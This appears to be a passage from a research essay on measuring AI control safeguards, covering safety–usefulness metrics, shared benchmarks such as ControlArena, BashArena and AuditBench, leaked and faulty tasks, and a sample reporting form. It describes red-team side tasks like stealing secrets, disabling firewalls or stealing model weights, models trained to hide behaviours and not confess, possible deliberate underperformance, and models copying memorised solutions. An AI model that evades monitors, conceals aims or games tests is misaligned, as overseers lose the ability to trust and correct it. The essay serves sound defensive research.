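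The cross-fit filter would help teams that count only attacks that work without safeguards. Suppose attacks on each of 100 tasks succeed half the time, and the safeguards do nothing. The team attacks each task once without safeguards and keeps the 50 tasks where the attack worked. When it repeats the attacks with safeguards, about 25 succeed, so the safeguards seem to stop half of them. Fresh runs without safeguards on the same 50 tasks would also give about 25 successes, so the team could see that the safeguards have no effect.

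The metric itself is a poor replacement for the safety score. As in any count of alarms, an alarm counts as a success even if it comes after the harm. Most of the suite also measures models' default behavior rather than their behavior when trying to cause harm. Emmons and colleagues note the same limit in their own measure, which they say complements adversarial tests but cannot replace them. In Astra's card, OpenAI reports its tests of deliberate evasion separately, as the share of attempts that escape the monitor.

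G-mean² also doesn't measure how much work gets done. Two teams could use the same monitor with the same threshold but handle flagged actions differently. One might block them all, while the other sends them to a reviewer who approves honest work within minutes. Their g-mean² would be identical, but the second team would complete more tasks. If evaluators used g-mean² as the safety axis of a frontier, false alarms would also count twice, because they would lower the true negative rate and reduce usefulness.

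OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a frontier plots g-mean² against the average pass rate on science, mathematics and programming tests, for models of several sizes at different levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer was often much easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, but slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this loss of capability a "monitorability tax". A developer can accept a larger tax to get a more monitorable model, much as it would trade usefulness for safety. But the pass rates come from separate tests without safeguards, so they measure what each model can do rather than how much of its work would survive monitoring and review.

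## Building a shared benchmark for control results

OpenAI's monitorability scores are comparable within one system card because OpenAI ran every model in it with the same monitor and environments. Separate research groups would have to agree on such conditions. They could share the tasks, the attacker, the score or the software that runs the experiments. Control researchers already have shared software and some shared tasks, but no agreed attacker and no score that works across settings.

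### What researchers already share

UK AISI launched ControlArena in October 2025 because each control study had needed custom infrastructure. The library contains ready-made settings, from simple programming problems to complex infrastructure codebases, along with common control measures and ways to score both honest work and attacks. Its analysis tools can also use saved logs to estimate how a broader rule, such as shutting a model down after repeated suspicious attempts, would have performed. UK AISI hopes the library will make results easier to share and reproduce. However, ControlArena provides no common score or ranking, and teams using it can still choose different models, attackers and audit budgets.

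UK AISI has also published a list of requirements for new settings. Besides a large gap between strong and weak models, it wants side tasks that need no permissions beyond those the main task needs, because the blue team could otherwise flag any use of the extra permission. It also wants settings where both teams can know the possible side tasks. In SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for covert sabotage, each main task instead has its own side task, and only the attacker is told what it is. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* points out that a blue team that keeps refining its safeguards against hidden side tasks may gradually learn what they are. Its scores would then rise even if the safeguards were no better.

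Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design* describes a setting built to meet similar requirements. It has 637 main tasks in system administration and programming, and four side tasks: running malware, stealing secrets, giving a user administrator rights and disabling the firewall. The paper also comes close to providing a common score within one setting by reporting rescaled usefulness and measuring safety at the threshold where the monitor flags 4% of honest runs.

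A budget of 4% of honest runs is generous. Redwood Research considers 1% or 0.1% more plausible in practice, but measuring safety at much smaller budgets would take far more runs. With one honest run per main task, 4% is 25 runs, 1% is six, and 0.1% is less than one. It also matters whether the rate is measured per run or per step. A run takes about 50 steps, so a monitor that wrongly flags 0.08% of steps will flag about 4% of honest runs.

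Researchers in alignment auditing, who search models for hidden aims or habits, have gone further towards a common score. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes that researchers build tools to raise an automated auditor's success rate on a standard set of test models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this plan in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI investigator questions each model, writes up to 25,000 tokens and makes ten guesses. It succeeds if another model judges any guess to be right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs without special tools and in 58.0% with the best tool.

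| What researchers could share | Control evaluations | Alignment auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Software | ControlArena | AuditBench's investigator and test code |
| Tasks | ControlArena's settings, BashArena | AuditBench's 56 models |
| Adversary | No agreed attacker | The same 56 models |
| Score | Only within single benchmarks | Share of runs that identify the hidden behaviour |

Auditing can have a common score sooner than control can, because its test models stay the same whatever tools the auditors build. In a control evaluation, the red team is supposed to adapt its attacks to the safeguards, so the test changes with them.

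### Attackers and models that go out of date

A frozen attacker would make safety scores comparable, but blue teams would learn to stop that particular attacker. AuditBench shows how much a ranking can depend on a fixed opponent. The best tool identified a model's hidden behaviour in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from documents describing the behaviour. On models that had learned from example conversations, the improvement was modest, and it largely disappeared when the models were trained harder not to confess. Some tools that helped with the easier models made the investigator worse on the harder ones.

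A benchmark can account for changes in attacker strength by releasing attackers in numbered versions. When a new version comes out, the organisers run several old control measures against both it and the previous one, which shows how much of any fall in safety is due to the attacker. The organisers still need a way to find strong attackers. UK AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* notes that current evaluations rely on researchers to identify the most effective attack strategies, and suggests training attackers by reinforcement learning instead. That would reduce this reliance, but two teams could still train attackers of different strength.

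New untrusted models cause a similar problem on both axes, because a more capable model completes more tasks and attacks better. Suppose a team reports a safety of 0.80 one year and 0.75 the next, after changing both the model and the safeguards. The table, which uses invented numbers, adds the two combinations the team did not report.

| | Old untrusted model | New untrusted model |
|---|---|---|
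| Old safeguards | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| New safeguards | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The new safeguards raise safety by 0.10 against the old model and by 0.15 against the new one. The reported score fell only because the new model is a stronger attacker. The team can separate the effects on usefulness in the same way if it can still run the old model.

A benchmark's setting eventually goes out of date because newer trusted models do nearly as well on its tasks as untrusted ones. Redwood Research adds that smarter models are more likely to find strategies that work in the setting but not in a real deployment. A benchmark therefore needs successor settings, and a period in which teams run the same measures in both the old and new settings.

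### Leaked tasks

Public tasks can end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this in which GPT-5 questioned three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to reproduce details that should not have been in their training data. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for some tasks.

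GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from release notes. Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Memory could account for a rise of that size, although this does not prove that it did.

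Leaked tasks and attacks could inflate a control benchmark's usefulness and safety scores. An untrusted model that had seen the main tasks would complete more of them, and a monitor trained on published attacks would recognise those attacks more easily. The measured safety–usefulness frontier would improve even if the safeguards worked no better on new tasks.

OpenAI recommends putting published tasks behind a password and marking them with canary strings, unusual pieces of text that let developers filter the tasks out of their training data. It also recommends writing new tasks privately. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. A compromise is to give reviewers access to the private tasks and publish each set when it is retired.

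### Models that recognise a test

Many AI models can tell when they are being evaluated, and some then behave better. A commenter on *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* found that models were good at detecting evaluations even after efforts to make the scenarios realistic. Another replied that this does not matter in a control evaluation, because the red team tells the model to attack. The model therefore already knows it is in some kind of test, and the evaluation measures what it can do rather than what it would choose to do.

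The reply works only if the model does not deliberately underperform as an attacker. The usefulness measurement could also be wrong if the model changed how hard it worked on honest tasks that looked like a test. A model recognizing that it is being tested is therefore less of a problem here than in tests of its inclinations, but a red team still has to show that it got the model's best effort.

### The cost of realistic settings

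Building a good test takes a long time. In the discussion of *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, a researcher who had worked on an earlier auditing model estimated that building it took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work. About 30% of that time probably went into a training technique that others can now reuse, and a similar model might take 1.5 to 3 months today. Sharing the results lets more groups benefit from the same work, which is a good argument for a common task set.

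Redwood Research saved money by having language models write BashArena's main tasks, but accepted weaker quality control. It had to design the four side tasks by hand because current models could not do so reliably. A blue team therefore has only four threats to defend against, and a ranking based on them may not hold for other side tasks.

UK AISI suggests making settings from real AI use. People would work in a code editor whose AI assistant was sometimes replaced by a version that tried to sabotage their work. This would provide realistic tasks and show how often people miss an attack. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* objects that today's AI agents have little autonomy and little access to dangerous resources, so their work may not resemble the deployments that control researchers worry about.

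The disagreement is partly about what realism is for. Redwood Research wants strategies that work in the setting to work in future deployments too. Since nobody knows the details of those deployments, it expects to learn only qualitative lessons, such as which strategies look promising. On that view, a setting can be realistic enough for comparing two kinds of safeguard even if its safety score doesn't predict the rate of harm elsewhere. Real usage data are more useful to a developer who wants to estimate the rate of harm from its current product.

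### Errors in the tasks

Even heavily reviewed benchmarks can contain many mistakes. Three experts checked each task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the full set of 500. Most of the faulty tests either required details of one specific solution or checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

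OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review by engineers put the number at 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower partly because it doesn't count tasks whose tests are too lenient.

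The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes. Copying may also explain some. The Decoder reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

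Redwood Research argues that control settings can tolerate more errors than capability benchmarks, because they mainly need the untrusted model to outperform the trusted one. The arithmetic supports this for errors that affect every system alike. In the earlier software repair example, the trusted model completed 40% of tasks, the safeguarded model 70% and the unrestricted model 80%. If a random 30% of the tasks became impossible, these scores would fall to 28%, 49% and 56%, but rescaled usefulness would still be 21/28 = 0.75. However, a two-point error in the safeguarded model's score would then change rescaled usefulness by 0.07 instead of 0.05.

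Other errors affect some safeguards more than others. Suppose one safeguard has the trusted model rewrite risky code, and strict tests reject the solutions to 5% of all tasks because the rewritten code uses different names. The safeguard's score falls from 49% to 44%, and its rescaled usefulness falls to 16/28 = 0.57, although the work is just as good. Errors in scoring attacks are worse, because a red team searches for the mildest action that counts as a success. BashArena therefore tests for effects, such as whether network traffic that should be blocked gets through the firewall, instead of listing forbidden commands.

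Control benchmarks also need audits, which should include tasks that models pass. OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed, so it could not estimate how many tests were too lenient.

### When the score becomes a target

A published ranking rewards teams for exploiting weaknesses in the setting. Removing internet access in BashArena lowers the share of tests passed only from 59% to 55%, but it makes three of the four side tasks impossible. A team could therefore score much higher on safety by adding a restriction that might be far too limiting in a real deployment. Redwood Research changes the setting when it finds such a strategy, or bans the strategy if a change would take too much work. It warns that bans work only if researchers can easily follow them.

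Li and colleagues recommend a common suite of 8 to 10 benchmarks that covers all the main kinds of risk. Ten settings would be harder to exploit than one, provided they do not share the same weakness. Teams could still tune their safeguards to ten public settings, so the organisers would also need to keep some side tasks hidden until the final test.

Some researchers object to progress metrics in general. One commenter on the auditing proposal argues that the deepest advances change which questions a field asks, so nobody can specify the right measure beforehand, and that a bad metric is worse than none. The post's author agrees about bad metrics but defends the auditing metric, because an auditor that finds a planted behaviour has solved a concrete problem. The author also describes control as easier to measure than alignment by design.

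Researchers can use a metric to guide their work today, or developers can use it later to assess a model that poses a real risk. One commenter thinks control's main advantage is in assessing risky models, because a developer could run a control evaluation on the actual model. A shared benchmark mainly guides research, so a high score on it would not replace that evaluation.

### Time to detection as an alternative

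The researcher who spent three months improving a safety–usefulness trade-off compares frontiers to a score for how accurately an interpretability tool could reconstruct a model's internal activity. Interpretability researchers spent years improving that score, but this did not bring them much closer to understanding the models. Frontiers may likewise improve without helping developers stop a bad model sooner, because weeks of investigation, escalation and legal review can pass between the alarm and the model's withdrawal. The researcher therefore prefers to measure time to detection, and would try to catch a bad model during training.

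A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose each attack has an independent chance s of being caught and stopped, and otherwise succeeds. If the model attempts D more attacks between the first alarm and its withdrawal, with the same safeguards still in place, the expected number of successful attacks is

(1 − s)/s + (1 − s) × D

The first term counts successes before the first alarm and the second counts those afterwards. The table assumes one attack a week.

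| Safety per attack (s) | Withdrawal after three weeks | Withdrawal after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | 1.87 | 0.72 |

The weaker safeguards with a fast response allow fewer successful attacks than the stronger ones with a slow response (0.72 versus 0.85). A frontier that leaves out response delay would rank them in the opposite order.

Time to detection is also flawed, because it depends on how often the model attacks. With a safety of 0.80, a model that attacks weekly is caught after 1.25 weeks on average, and one that attacks monthly after 1.25 months. The second result looks much worse, but the safeguards are equally good, since both models succeed an average of 0.25 times before the first alarm. In a control evaluation the red team would choose how often to attack, so two teams could report very different times for the same safeguards.

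A quick response to an alarm also cannot undo harm that is complete at the first successful attack. If a model tries to steal its own weights, its first attempt has a 1 − s = 0.20 chance of success, however quickly the developer responds. Safety per attack is the more important number for such harms, and the delay matters more for harms that add up.

The criticism is therefore a good reason to measure the delay in addition to frontiers. A developer can time its response in a drill and estimate expected harm for several attack rates. Catching a model during training is also compatible with control evaluations, since a team can test safeguards on training runs the same way it tests them on deployed models.

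### A one-page reporting form

Researchers can make results easier to compare by reporting them in the same form, even before they agree on a benchmark. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) examined published evaluations of more than 22,000 models and found 31 reporting formats. It offers a common file format that records where each result came from, how the model was run and what the metric means, and that can include results for individual test items. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) builds on such records and flags missing settings and differences in set-up. The similarly named *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a concise summary that people can read.

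Li and colleagues propose that every agent safety benchmark report at least eight things:

- the threat model and the agent's level of authority
- how realistic the environment is
- a joint measure of safety and usefulness
- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
- harm weighted by severity
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the evaluators checked any AI judge
- the correlation with capability benchmarks

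This list needs some changes for control results. The form should report the raw operating points instead of a joint measure, because a joint measure can't be calculated from separate attack and honest runs. It should report honest work rejected by the safeguards instead of refusals. It should also give the scores of the trusted and untrusted models, which show the role of capability more directly than a correlation would. The audit budget, the testing effort and the anchors should be added too.

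*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, suggests adding an entry that states which results would rule a concern in or out. It also warns that some details could help malicious users. A control team can publish each attack's success rate while keeping the attack private.

The form below describes an invented result.

| Entry | Invented result |
|---|---|
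| Setting | Code maintenance in a container; private tasks, open to outside reviewers |
| Forbidden outcome | Disabling a security check; one outcome, so no severity weights |
| Attacker's position | Can edit and run code; knows the safeguards |
| Safety | Share of all attack runs in which the check still works at the end |
| Usefulness | Share of honest tasks that pass all tests; cheating counts as failure |
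| Control measure | Monitor, human review of flagged runs, no network access |
| Audit budget | 1% or 5% of honest runs (4 or 20 of 400) |
| Reviewers, 1% budget | Missed 4 of 58 attacks; rejected 1 of 4 honest runs |
| Reviewers, 5% budget | Missed 6 of 76 attacks; rejected 5 of 20 honest runs |
| Models | Named versions; trusted model alone completes 160 of 400 tasks, unrestricted untrusted model 320 |
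| Testing effort | Four strategies on 50 pilot tasks at the 5% budget, with 11, 8, 5 and 3 successes; strongest one repeated on 100 new tasks, one attempt each |
| Judge | Automated test; people checked 50 verdicts and found no errors |
| Operating point, 1% budget | Usefulness 0.76 (0.72 to 0.80); safety 0.62 (0.52 to 0.71) |
| Operating point, 5% budget | Usefulness 0.75 (0.71 to 0.79); safety 0.78 (0.69 to 0.85) |
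| How attacks ended, 1% budget | 54 stopped, 8 failed unaided, 38 succeeded |
| How attacks ended, 5% budget | 70 stopped, 8 failed unaided, 22 succeeded |
| Anchors, same tasks and attack | No safeguards: safety 0.10. Standard monitor at the 5% budget: usefulness 0.78, safety 0.66 |
| Difference from standard monitor, 5% budget | Safety 12 points higher (2 to 21); usefulness 3 points lower (0.5 to 5.5) |
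| Result that would count against the measure | No gain in safety over the standard monitor at the 5% budget |
| Time from alarm to withdrawal | Not tested |

The intervals for the operating points are 95% Wilson intervals. The intervals for the differences use the paired results. The new measure stopped 18 attacks that the standard monitor did not, and the standard monitor stopped 6 that the new measure did not. Of the honest tasks, 6 were completed only under the new measure and 18 only under the standard monitor.

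The form permits some comparisons and rules out others:

| Comparison | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| With the standard monitor in this setting, at the 5% budget | Yes. The new measure is safer but less useful, so neither dominates. |
| With a measure that another team tested under the same conditions | Yes, and more precisely if both teams release the result of each run. |
| With a safety score that leaves out attacks that failed unaided | Yes, after recalculation. Safety at the 5% budget becomes 70/92 = 0.76. |
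| With a score based on the stronger of two attack strategies | Roughly. The pilot results imply an average safety of 0.82 for two strategies, against 0.78 for all four. |
| With a result at a 0.1% audit budget | No. The team would need thousands of honest runs to set that threshold. |
| With a measure tested only in another setting | Provisionally, if both teams ran the same anchors and the gap between the anchors is similar in both settings. |
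| With a raw safety score from a setting without these anchors | No. |

The first comparison still depends on the stakes. The new measure gains 12 points of safety and loses 3 points of usefulness, so on these estimates it is the better choice if a point of safety is worth more than a quarter of a point of usefulness. The result at the 1% budget is less certain than its intervals indicate, because four flagged runs out of 400 are compatible with a true false alarm rate from 0.4% to 2.5%. A review team with time for only 1% of runs might receive more than twice as many as it could inspect.
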